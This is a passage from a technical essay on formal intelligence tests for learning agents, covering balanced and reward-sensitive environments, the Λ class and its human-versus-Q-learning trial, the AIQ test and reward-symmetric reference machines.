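A small change can make a trap meet both conditions. Suppose that behind one door an agent gets 0.9 or 1 at each step, depending on its action, and behind the other it gets −1 or −0.9. The random agent's averages behind the doors are 0.95 and −0.95, which cancel out. Choosing a door gives no reward, so the environment is reward-sensitive with n = 2. Two ways of acting behind the same door can differ by 0.1 per action, or 2 over 20 actions, so the environment also meets the stricter threshold when n is at least 20.

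It still has almost the same effect as the original trap. The worst average behind the good door is 0.9 and the best behind the bad door is −0.9, so the agent's uninformed first choice changes its average by at least 1.8. Everything it does afterwards changes the average by at most 0.1.

A tester could exclude this version by using the threshold with a smaller n. With n = 1, one action must give 1 and another −1 after every history. The agent can then get the maximum reward at every later step whatever it has done, so no traps remain. But this also excludes every task in which the agent has to give up some reward now to get more later. The diagonal environment with two actions still meets the condition.

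The test's treatment of response time does work against diagonal environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want an environment to respond in much less time than the agent takes to act, but an environment that runs a copy of the agent needs at least as long as the agent on the same computer. The delay also raises the environment's complexity under Ktmax, by about 30 bits if the copy takes a billion computing steps.

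However, an environment may not have to run the copy. For example, the stay-or-switch agent always loses to the alternating pattern described earlier. An environment that follows this pattern with rewards of 1 and −1 responds immediately and meets both conditions. If the test draws this environment, the environment counts as much as any other in the final average, because the weights affect only which environments the test draws.

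In item response theory, a question has negative discrimination if stronger examinees fail it more often than weaker ones, and psychometricians usually take that as a sign of a faulty question. Neither of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's conditions tests for negative discrimination. Reward-sensitivity requires that an agent's behaviour can affect its rewards, but not that more capable agents get higher rewards.

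### What the conditions leave out, and what rescoring keeps

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the restriction to reward-sensitive environments "simply a practical thing". The description is fair for wholly indifferent environments, since removing such an environment doesn't change the ranking.

It is less convincing for traps. In the version of the two-door trap with a sign, an agent that reads the sign gets 1 forever and one that ignores it may get −1 forever, so the environment clearly separates the two. It fails the condition only because the agent's actions after the choice don't affect its rewards. An examiner who only wanted to save time could keep the environment and move on once the agent had gone through a door.

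The practical defence also conflicts with another claim in the same paper. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that a general, well-founded and formal test of intelligence provides a definition of it, although a definition doesn't automatically provide a test. They present the versions of their formula that include both conditions as new definitions of universal intelligence. If the test defines intelligence, excluding environments from it affects what "intelligence" means, and saving time isn't enough to justify that.

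Their case for balance is stronger. They think a tester can in general make any environment balanced while "preserving its essence", and a simple method supports this claim. If an environment has rewards between 0 and 1, the tester can subtract from each reward the amount a random agent could expect at that step. The new rewards are between −1 and 1, and the random agent's expected total is 0. Every agent loses the same amount at each step, so the differences between agents stay the same. Doing this in every environment in Υ would lower all scores by the random agent's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

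The tester must subtract the same amount whatever the agent has done. If the amount depended on the agent's history, it would be 1 behind the good door and 0 behind the bad one. Both doors would then lead to 0 forever, so choosing well would no longer matter.

Calculating the random agent's expected rewards exactly can take a long time, since two actions over 30 steps allow about a billion sequences. For games, where random players don't usually average 0, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest the easier method of running random players repeatedly and adjusting the scores accordingly. This should work well because average rewards stay between −1 and 1, so 10,000 independent runs give an estimate of the random player's average with a standard error of at most 0.01.

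This kind of rescoring preserves the differences between agents, so it also preserves perverse behaviour. In the game with the gun, a player who has learned to say yes still does worse on the thirteenth note than one who says no.

The repair for draughts similarly adds a small difference between outcomes that would otherwise count the same. It makes a late loss slightly better than an early one, just as the near-trap adds a difference of 0.1 behind each door. If this change preserves the essence of draughts, then the near-trap preserves the essence of the trap.

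## The Λ environment class, its trial on people and programs, and later weightings

Every environment in the class Λ is balanced and reward-sensitive. Hernández-Orallo (2010) designed the class in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* so that its environments distinguish between agents, and so that a program can generate them automatically and calculate their complexity. In 2011, he and his colleagues tested people and a learning program on a simplified version, and the two groups scored almost the same. They attributed the similar scores to the mix of environments. Two later proposals changed how a test chooses and weights its environments.

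### Cells, objects and fading rewards

*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) describes the class in detail. Each environment has a space made of cells joined by one-way arrows. Each arrow is labelled with an action, so an agent that takes action 2 follows the arrow labelled 2 out of its current cell. One action always leaves the agent where it is, and the agent can get from any cell to any other. Grids and mazes fit this description. With only two actions, the space must be a ring, because one action keeps the agent in place and the other has to lead through all the cells.

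The cells contain objects, which may stand still, repeat a pattern or react to what is around them. Two special objects, Good and Evil, produce the rewards. At each step, Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one, typically 1/2 and −1/2. The agent collects and removes any reward in the cell it enters. Uncollected rewards halve at each step, so both objects leave a fading trail. An agent gets 1/2 if it moves straight to the cell where it sees Good, 1/4 if it arrives one step later and 1/8 if it arrives two steps later.

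The agent can't see the rewards, but it sees Good and Evil as different symbols. Following Good would be an easy way to score well, so the class lets Good and Evil make several moves in a single step.

Markov algorithms, which are lists of rules for rewriting text, generate both the space and the behaviour of the objects. These algorithms can express any computation, so an object can follow any computable rule. The length of the list measures complexity, so a regular grid of 100 by 100 cells is usually simpler than an irregular space with far fewer cells.

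### Why Λ environments are balanced and reward-sensitive

Good and Evil run the same program and start in different cells chosen at random. Only the agent can tell them apart, because they appear as the same symbol to every other object, including Good and Evil themselves.

Swapping Good and Evil throughout any possible run of the random agent reverses the sign of every reward. The swapped run is as likely as the original, because the random agent ignores what it sees and everything else treats the two objects alike. The random agent's expected reward is therefore 0 at each step, which satisfies even the stricter version of balance.

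Individual runs can differ greatly from this average. In Insa Cabrera's example, Good and Evil move left around a ring unless the agent shares a cell with one of them, in which case both move right. From one starting position, the agent can meet only Evil, so a random agent loses on average. If the two objects swap starting places, the agent can meet only Good. Each run is therefore either hostile or benevolent, and the environment is balanced only because the two starts are equally likely.

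Hernández-Orallo therefore added a rule that repeatedly swaps the positions of Good and Evil after a random number of steps. With c cells and a actions, that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to c^a. For nine cells and three actions, the maximum is 729 steps, so an exercise of 80 steps has about an 11 per cent chance of including a swap.

The Λ environments are reward-sensitive because the agent's total reward differs depending on whether it stays in its cell or goes to one that contains Good or Evil. If it stays, it gets 0 from then on, because Good and Evil leave no reward in a cell they share with the agent. If it goes, it finds a reward on the way or when it arrives, because an uncollected reward shrinks but never reaches 0. The journey takes fewer moves than there are cells.

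The difference can be tiny. On a ring of nine cells, a reward of 1/2 that is eight moves away shrinks to 1/256 by the time the agent reaches it. The proof also requires known starting positions, because when averaged over random starts, every fixed sequence of actions has an expected total reward of 0, for the same reason that the random agent does.

Since an agent can always stay put, Λ limits what an adversary can do. An agent that stays put until it sees Good in a neighbouring cell, and then moves there, never gets a negative reward. So no environment in Λ can give it −1 at every step, as a diagonal environment can. But if Good and Evil both keep at least two moves away, this agent never moves and its total stays at 0, while a bolder agent could collect part of Good's trail.

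### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects them as rewards arrive.

The test used a much simpler version of Λ. Good and Evil repeated a fixed list of moves regardless of what the agent did, and there were no other objects. The test also didn't adapt to the agent's level. It had seven environments, ranging from three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and each larger one lasted 10 more, up to 80, for a total of 350 steps. At an estimated four seconds per action, a person would need a little over 20 minutes.

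The 20 participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them a hint that Q-learning didn't have. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle marked a negative one. The experimenters generated 20 versions of the test and gave each version to one person and to Q-learning.

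| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

An analysis of variance found no significant difference between people and Q-learning (p = 0.506). The number of cells made no significant difference either (p = 0.877).

The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between the human and Q-learning means, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the two were equally good, but it makes a large human lead on this test unlikely.

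Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated an environment's complexity by compressing the list of moves that Good and Evil repeated and measuring the length of the result. Both people and Q-learning did worse when the list was more complex, and both correlations were significant. When each size of space was considered separately, the correlation was significant for Q-learning at all seven sizes but for people at only two. One possible reason is that people could carry over what they had learned from one environment to the next, whereas Q-learning started afresh each time.

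Q-learning had a different advantage, because the researchers had tuned its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in environments of this kind. The people had no comparable preparation.

### What the trial says about the two conditions

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because it failed to show a difference in intelligence between people and Q-learning that they were confident existed. They compared the result with earlier work in which a fairly simple program scored well on IQ tests. They argued that a test may work for people and for machines separately, yet fail to place both on one scale.

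They thought the universal distribution was a more basic problem than sample size or exercise length, because it gives most of its weight to very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted more environments that react to the agent, contain other agents or let it build on earlier knowledge. Longer exercises might have favoured Q-learning, which needs many interactions, and people already found some of the complex patterns very difficult.

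The result is not evidence against balance or reward-sensitivity, because the researchers used only environments that meet those conditions and did not compare them with environments that don't. Both groups scored well above the 0 expected of a random agent, so the environments did separate learning from random action, although they did not separate the two kinds of learner.

The way Λ achieves balance may have contributed to this failure. In every environment, the agent has to find out which of two symbols brings good rewards and then stay close to it. A person's wider abilities help little once the symbols are clear and the objects repeat a short list of moves. A designer could achieve balance differently, for example by subtracting the random agent's expected reward, which would allow a wider variety of tasks.

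The trial also provides little evidence about adversaries. Good and Evil followed their lists whatever the agent did, so no environment could react to an agent's habits, let alone exploit them.

### Environments populated by other agents

At the same conference, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues proposed a different source of environments in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011). Under most reference machines, a randomly drawn environment has almost no chance of containing another intelligent agent. They compared testing in such environments to designing an intelligence test for Mars. Human intelligence evolved among other animals and other people, so they wanted a test to give more weight to social environments.

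Their proposal is the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two naturalists who discovered natural selection. It defines a population by a repeated process:

1. Draw an environment that can hold several agents, with probability 2^(−K), and fill it with agents drawn in the same way.
2. Let the agents act, and record each agent's average reward R.
3. Remove each agent with a probability of δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, and replace it with a newly drawn one.
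4. With a small probability, replace the environment but keep the agents.
5. Return to step 2.

The constants δ and ε set the death rate. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, compared with 6 per cent for an average of 0 and 11 per cent for an average of −1. After i rounds, the process gives a distribution of degree i. Higher-degree distributions should contain more agents that do well among other agents.

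There are no genes, mutations or offspring, and all agents have the same "body", meaning the same possible actions and observations. Replacing the environment stops agents from specialising in one place. What remains from one environment to the next is mainly the other agents, so the process should favour agents that can deal with others.

Adversaries appear again in this distribution, as competitors. If rewards are limited, one agent can gain by predicting another and getting to the reward first. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a predator and prey that try to anticipate each other, the predator to meet the prey and the prey to avoid the predator. The better predictor has the advantage, as in Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader. If each could work out any computable rule the other might follow, they could face decisions that neither can make in finite time.

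A diagonal environment is in the test merely because its program exists, whereas a competitor has to earn rewards to survive. An agent designed only to defeat one opponent would usually do badly when that opponent was absent, so selection would tend to remove it. The distribution therefore gives a reason to include some adversaries and neglect others without anyone judging which are fair.

That reason depends on accepting evolution among other agents as the right model for a test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that some reference machine could produce roughly the same distribution, but finding that machine would be much like defining the distribution itself. Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, so as a substitute they suggest testing a first group of agents, keeping those with the best scores, and using them to populate the next test.

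### How company upsets the balance

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tested what happens when several agents share a Λ environment. They used 100 environments with nine cells and six agents:

- an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next
- a follower that moved to Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell
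- a random agent
- three learning programs: Q-learning and two related methods.

When each agent was alone, the random agent averaged 0, as the theory predicts. The follower averaged slightly more than 0.5, and the learning programs came close to that average only after 10,000 steps.

The researchers then put all six agents in the same environment and split each reward equally between the agents in its cell. The random agent's average fell below 0. The proof of balance requires that only the agent being tested can distinguish Good from Evil. Here, the oracle and the follower could also distinguish them, so they took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones.

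The learning programs did no better than the random agent. The researchers blamed the number of situations each program had to learn. A single agent, Good and Evil can occupy nine cells in at most 648 ways. Adding two agents raises this to about 52,000, and adding five raises it to about 38 million. Strong opponents were not the main cause, because the learning programs still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps when only the random agent was with them. With only the three learning programs present, Q-learning and one other got close to 0.2, but this took 100,000 steps.

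Sharing all rewards equally didn't solve the problem. Each program then received the group's average reward, which made it harder to tell whether its own action had been good.

These results complicate the case for social environments. Even a random agent can make a task much harder by moving about, so a low score needn't reflect poor social skills. An agent's score also depends on which other agents are present, and a score of 0 no longer corresponds to random play. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested in 2011 that balance and reward-sensitivity could still apply if extended to several agents. The 2012 experiment shows that adding agents to Λ is not enough to extend them.

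### Difficulty as the length of a solution

The second proposal keeps single-agent environments but weights them differently. It builds on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's earlier test in which people continue series of letters. One of the easier items is "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". The difficulty of a series depends on the shortest program that generates it, taking running time into account. That program is also the solution, because anyone who knows it can continue the series.

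In an interactive environment, the task and the solution are different programs, and a complex environment can have a very simple solution. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, revised in 2015, therefore bases difficulty on the solution. He puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls a policy acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The difficulty h of an environment is then the length in bits of its shortest acceptable policy:

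h(μ) = min { L(π) : expected score of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }

An agent's result at each difficulty is the share of environments at that difficulty in which it is acceptable, with each environment weighted by 2^(−K). Its overall score is the sum of these results. Under Υ, simple environments dominate the total, but here every difficulty can have the same weight. The sum stays finite because any environment in which an 80-bit policy is acceptable has a difficulty of at most 80, so that policy scores zero at every higher difficulty.

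The table applies this definition to environments from earlier sections, with scores from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. Only the examples in the first and last rows are Hernández-Orallo's.

| Environment | A short acceptable policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 1 | Anything | Lowest possible |
| Nine buttons out of ten win | Press at random | Very low |
| One button out of ten wins | Always press that button | Low |
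| One door leads to 1 forever, the other to 0 forever | Go through the good door | Low |
| Diagonal environment of an agent π | Run a copy of π and do something else | At most slightly more than the length of π |
| Guess the toss of a fair coin | None, since no policy expects more than 0.5 | Infinite |
| Always gives 0 | None | Infinite |

An environment that an agent can solve by acting randomly stays in the test but counts as easy, because Hernández-Orallo treats the random agent as a simple policy, even though a particular random sequence of actions could need a very long program. An environment that no policy solves has infinite difficulty, so it belongs to no level and never affects the score. He argues that trivial or meaningless tasks usually end up at one of these extremes, which lets a tester concentrate on the levels between them.

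This scheme does not use balance. Hernández-Orallo considered measuring difficulty by the random agent's expected score, but decided that the score only provides a baseline, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the table, the random agent scores 0.9 in one ten-button game and 0.1 in the other, but a very short policy solves either of them, so the baseline matters less here.

The scheme is less successful with traps. It defines difficulty by the length of a solution rather than by how hard the solution is to discover from inside the environment. The two-door environment therefore counts as easy, since "go left" is a short policy, and an agent that guesses wrong fails an easy task through bad luck.

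Diagonal environments also remain, and many have low difficulty. The diagonal environment for the stay-or-switch agent, for example, needs only a policy that alternates buttons, starting with right. Weighting all difficulty levels equally can also give the diagonal environment of a long program more weight, relative to simple environments, than it has in Υ.

The tolerance can exclude useful environments too. In the coin-guessing game, an agent that always makes a valid guess has an expected score of 0.5 and one that never does gets 0, but the scheme treats them alike because neither reaches 0.9. A tester could make the game usable by rescaling its rewards so that the best possible policy scores 1. In discussing the choice of tolerance, Hernández-Orallo similarly notes that a tester can always transform an environment's scores to suit a fixed threshold.

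Program length also doesn't account for computing time. A short program that tries every possible combination may take centuries to open a safe, yet the safe would count as easy. Hernández-Orallo considers adding the logarithm of the number of computing steps to the length, as the C-test did. But a very short, very slow policy could then be acceptable in environments of any difficulty, so the sum over difficulty levels might no longer be finite. The tester would have to limit the computing time or give less weight to harder levels.

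Finding the shortest acceptable policy takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness had pointed out that the C-test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one program of 15 symbols. Their own method samples programs directly, without computing their complexity. Hernández-Orallo replied that a tester can do the heavy computation before the test, just as psychometricians discard questions beforehand if their difficulty is doubtful or they don't discriminate between examinees. He preferred a few well-understood tasks to thousands of useless ones.

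## Pairing every environment with a copy whose rewards are reversed

Reversing the sign of every reward in the benevolent ten-button game described earlier produces the hostile one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test excludes both as unbalanced. But if a tester includes both with equal weight, the random agent's averages of 0.8 and −0.8 cancel, and an agent that finds a good button in each still averages close to 1. A tester who pairs every environment with its reversed copy can therefore keep hostile and benevolent environments without distorting the baseline.

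### Random programs with a sign bit

Legg and Veness used this idea in their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a practical approximation of Υ. They generate each environment by drawing random bits until they have a complete program. Short programs are drawn more often, much as Υ gives them more weight, so the score is the plain average of the agent's results over all the programs drawn.

The programs are written in Urban Müller's BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces a random symbol. In each cycle, a program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions, and it writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. The default version has five symbols, so the agent has five actions.

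The first bit of each program determines whether the machine negates the rewards. The shortest useful program reads the latest action and outputs it as the reward. With the bit off, the highest-numbered action gives 100 and the lowest gives −100, and turning the bit on reverses these rewards. An agent that always takes the highest-numbered action gets 100 in one version and −100 in the other, while an agent that learns can approach 100 in both.

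Since the first bit is random, the random agent's expected score is 0. Legg and Veness credit Hernández-Orallo and Dowe with this baseline but don't require it of every environment. They also ran each program twice, once with each value of the bit, to reduce sampling error. The random agent's two results largely offset each other. For the other agents, the improvement was usually less than a factor of 1.5, as expected if learners often do well in both versions.

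For AIQ, Legg and Veness discard any program that lacks an instruction to read or an instruction to write, because it needs the first to respond to the agent and the second to give a reward. They also discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle, which leaves about 90 per cent. Both rules treat a program and its reward-reversed copy alike, because negating the rewards doesn't change the instructions.

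The time limit probably removes most diagonal environments that run a copy of a learning program, because 1,000 steps of BF are rarely enough to run one. Legg and Veness planned to raise the limit as hardware improved, which would admit more of these environments. A short program that defeats an agent without copying it can already run within the current limit.

They also reduced testing time without excluding any programs. They sorted programs into groups by length and by the instructions they contained, then drew more samples from the groups in which an agent's results varied most. Each group keeps its original weight in the final average. If every program in a group gives an agent about the same result, a few samples are enough. This sampling method made the test about four times as efficient. It also weakens Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's practical argument for exclusion, because uninformative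 environments need not take much testing time.

### Six agents and a second attempt

Legg and Veness tested the random agent and five agents that learn. After 100,000 cycles, the random agent scored 0 and the others ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. The table lists them in that order, from lowest to highest. All scores were lower in shorter tests, but the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learns slowly.

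Legg and Veness published the scores only as a graph. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the test with newly generated programs and reported how much his best scores differed from theirs. The table gives his score minus theirs, with the margin of error.

| Agent | How it chooses | After 1,000 cycles | After 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | Takes the action with the best average reward so far, with occasional random actions | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
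| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a reward | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The order was the same as before. The larger differences for MC-AIXI may come from its settings, since Legg and Veness had not published the ones they used. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings. Their average score after 100,000 cycles was 47.5, but one group averaged only about 27 and another about 52. He noted that the settings affected scores more than the type of agent did.

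He also got different results from Legg and Veness when he varied the number of actions. They had reported similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, but in his tests every agent except Freq did worse as the number grew, and the agents' ranking changed. He suggested that the agents' settings might be too closely tuned to the five-symbol version.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judged the AIQ test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were so small that he thought the environments might not be complex enough. Even so, in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he called AIQ the most suitable practical test then available.

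### Programs that pass the filter and reveal nothing

Many useless environments remain after the exclusions. For example, a program can read the agent's action, overwrite it with a random symbol and give that symbol as the reward. It contains both required instructions, but nothing the agent does affects its rewards. Vadinský lists such programs among several classes that needed study, along with programs whose reward always depends on chance and programs that never provide an observation.

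Pairing doesn't change the average reward of a program that rewards at random, which is 0 with either sign. Like other indifferent environments, such programs narrow the range of scores. If they make up a fifth of the sample, even a perfect agent can't average more than 80, and every difference between agents is a fifth smaller than it would be without these programs. In 2016, Vadinský listed the actual effect on agents' scores as an open question, along with how high a score anyone could achieve in practice.

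He later analysed what the programs do, to improve the test's environments. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) used a modified version of the machine to compare Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, although the neural networks started lower. That could mean the three methods are equally capable, or that the test has too few environments in which a more powerful learner has an advantage.

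### Dual agents and dual environments

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) applies pairing to Υ itself. It allows rewards between −1 and 1 and includes every computable environment in which each agent's expected total reward exists and stays between −1 and 1. The total must be required to exist because it may never settle once rewards can be negative. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

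Their method depends on reversing both agents and environments. Let h be a history and h′ the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent π is the agent π′ that acts as π would if every reward had been a punishment and every punishment a reward:

π′(a | h) = π(a | h′)

The dual of an environment μ is the environment μ′ that gives each observation o and reward r with the probability that μ would give o and −r:

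μ′(o, r | h) = μ(o, −r | h′)

The rewards in the history on the right-hand side are also reversed, because μ's next reward may depend on earlier ones. The dual must therefore compute μ's response from a history containing the rewards that μ itself would have given.

Alexander and Hutter prove that

V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ).

Any history that π and μ′ can produce has a counterpart with the signs of the rewards reversed, which π′ and μ produce with the same probability. The two totals are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign.

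The right-hand side contains the dual agent, not π, so an agent's gains in the dual environment cancel its losses in the original environment only if it and its dual would do equally well there. This is always true of an agent that ignores rewards. Reversing the rewards doesn't change its behaviour, so it is its own dual, and its values in the two environments are opposites.

Subtracting 1 from every reward would also turn rewards into punishments, but it can push an environment's total reward outside the permitted range, whereas reversing signs can't. Subtracting 1 also changes behaviour less. A gambler who knows the odds of several slot machines and has to keep playing will choose the same one if each payout falls by a dollar. If each payout instead becomes a loss of the same size, the gambler will avoid that machine because it is now the worst.

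### A reference machine that treats both signs alike

Each environment needs the same weight as its dual for the paired values to cancel in Υ. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if K(μ) = K(μ′) for every computable environment, and they show how to build one from an existing machine. Every program on the new machine starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, each one bit long. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the original machine would. After NEG, it does the same but with the signs of the rewards in the history reversed, then reverses the sign of the resulting reward.

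On the new machine, every program for an environment has a partner of equal length for the dual. The two environments therefore have the same complexity, which is one bit more than the smaller of their complexities on the old machine. If an environment took 20 bits on the old machine and its dual took 23, both take 21 on the new one. The construction needs an encoding that lets the machine detect where the history begins in its input, but these are easy to find. Alexander and Hutter note that Legg and Veness had already used an initial bit in this way.

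On any symmetric machine, an agent π and its dual π′ have opposite scores, Υ(π′) = −Υ(π). Every agent that ignores rewards therefore scores exactly 0, whether it acts at random, always presses the same button or follows a complex fixed routine. If one agent scores higher than another, its dual scores lower than the other's dual. Leike and Hutter, whose scale runs from 0 to 1, describe a similar choice of prior as a natural way to set the random agent's score to 1/2.

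Symmetry also prevents an examiner from rigging a test against AIXI with a heavily weighted two-door trap. If heaven gives a total of 1 and hell gives −1, the trap's dual is the same trap with the doors swapped, so every agent gets a total of 0 from the pair.

Alexander and Hutter suggest treating the names of actions similarly. Any machine can be adapted so that relabelling the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. An agent that always chooses left then gets the same score as one that always chooses right.

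### A loss that the reversed copy does not return

The cancellation fails for agents that respond to rewards, such as the stay-or-switch agent, which starts with left, repeats a button after a reward and switches after a punishment. This agent's diagonal environment runs a copy of the agent for two rounds and gives −1/2 when the player's button matches the copy's choice and 1/2 when it differs.

In this environment, the agent presses left, matches the copy and gets −1/2. It then switches to right, as the copy does, and gets another −1/2, for a total of −1.

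The dual environment rewards the agent for matching the copy, so pressing left gives 1/2. The agent therefore presses left again. But the copy sees the reversed history, in which left brought a punishment, so it switches to right. The buttons now differ, and the agent gets −1/2. Its total in the dual is 0, which does not offset the loss of 1 in the original environment.

The table shows what five agents get from this pair.

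| Agent | Diagonal environment of stay-or-switch | Its dual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-or-switch, starting with left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Presses left, then right, whatever happens | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always presses left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with left, switches after a reward, repeats after a punishment | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first environment, the second agent makes the same moves as the stay-or-switch agent and loses just as much. It recovers the whole loss in the dual because it makes the same moves there. An agent that always presses left also loses everything in its own diagonal environment, with a total of −1, and gets 1 in that environment's dual.

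The last agent in the table is the dual of stay-or-switch. It gets 1 from this pair, the most any agent can get, even though its rule of abandoning whatever works looks foolish. In the first round, an agent can't tell which of the two environments it is in, so anything it gains in that round in one environment is matched by an equal loss in the other. Stay-or-switch gets the lowest possible sum.

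More rounds make the result worse. The dual environment rewards a player for doing what the dual agent would do. With two buttons, stay-or-switch and its dual make opposite choices after every reward or punishment, so the dual environment penalises stay-or-switch in every round except the first. In ten rounds worth 0.1 each, the agent gets −1 in its diagonal environment and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in the dual, so the reversed copy adds to the loss it was supposed to cancel.

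For a deterministic agent with two actions, the sum for such a pair is

−2d,

where d is the share of the rewards in the dual environment that come from rounds in which the agent's choice differs from its dual's. This share is 0 for an agent that ignores rewards, 1/2 for stay-or-switch in two rounds and 0.9 in ten. Pairing therefore gives full compensation to agents that don't learn from rewards and the least to those that respond to every one.

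A symmetric reference machine can make this pair dominate the test. If an examiner uses Hibbard's method to build a machine around the two-round environment, adding the POS and NEG keywords to its one-bit program produces two-bit programs for the environment and its dual, so each has a weight of 1/4. The stay-or-switch agent then scores close to −1/4, the random agent scores 0, and the agent that abandons whatever works scores close to 1/4. Symmetry therefore ensures that the random agent scores 0, but not that better learners score above it.

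### Zero in every environment and zero in total

Balance requires the random agent's expected total to be 0 in each environment, whereas pairing makes it 0 only when the tester adds up both halves of each pair. If a tester instead drew environments one at a time, and every draw produced one of the two ten-button games, the random agent's average would be near 0.8 or −0.8 after one draw, and its standard error would still be 0.08 after 100 draws. Legg and Veness remove this error by running both versions of each program.

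Pairing cancels the rewards of some agents whose average in a balanced environment isn't zero. In the game with white and black balls from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, a robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, although the environment is balanced. It averages −1/2 in the reversed copy, so its average across the pair is 0.

A tester can also turn a pair into a single balanced environment by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose which of the two to run. The random agent's expected reward is then 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, which averages to zero. The class Λ does something similar by placing Good and Evil at random. A tester who applies the rule of balance strictly must exclude the two ten-button games if they count as two environments, but may keep them if they count as one.

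*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) extends this merging to all the environments in a measure. It covers any measure that averages an agent's totals with fixed weights adding up to 1 and uses only environments in which the expected running total also stays between −1 and 1. For every such measure, there is a single environment in which each agent's expected total equals its score on the measure. This environment behaves as if one of the measure's environments were drawn at random at the start, with the weights as probabilities, and then run.

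If the measure is symmetric, the random agent's expected total in this one environment is 0, so the whole test is balanced in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense. Whether a test is balanced therefore depends partly on how the tester separates one environment from the next. This choice matters in practice, because a tester with time for only a few environments needs each one to be informative. It is less clear why the choice should determine which challenges belong to a definition of intelligence.

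### Mixing an agent with its dual

The same paper also considers mixtures of agents. Suppose someone tosses a coin before each test and runs one agent for heads and another for tails. The expected score should be the average of the two agents' scores. In the formal theory, however, an agent is a rule that chooses each action from the history alone, so it can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Alexander and colleagues show that the mixed agent can instead use its own past actions as evidence about which of the two agents it has been acting as, and choose the next action accordingly.

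For example, an equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" presses each button with probability 1/2 in the first round. If it presses left, only "always left" could have made that choice, so the mixture presses left from then on. Its expected total reward in every environment is the average of the two agents' totals.

This settles a question from the 2021 paper. Alexander and Hutter had argued informally that an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act as π or as its dual, π′, should score 0, since swapping heads and tails makes no real difference. Such a mixture is its own dual. If a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual, then the scores of π and π′ average 0, so they are opposites. Conversely, if dual agents always have opposite scores, an agent that is its own dual has a score equal to its own negative, which must be 0.

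A tester who accepts the modest requirement must therefore accept the stronger one. The modest requirement applies not only to agents that ignore rewards, such as the random agent, but also to an agent that changes buttons after any large reward or punishment, because that agent is also its own dual. Alexander and colleagues present the equivalence as some justification for considering symmetry a desirable property of a reference machine, and so as a partial answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what such properties might be.

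Mixtures spread the loss in the diagonal environment but don't remove it. In the two-round example, an equal mixture of stay-or-switch and its dual gets −1/2 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second. These rewards sum to 0 because the dual's gain of 1 offsets the loss of 1.

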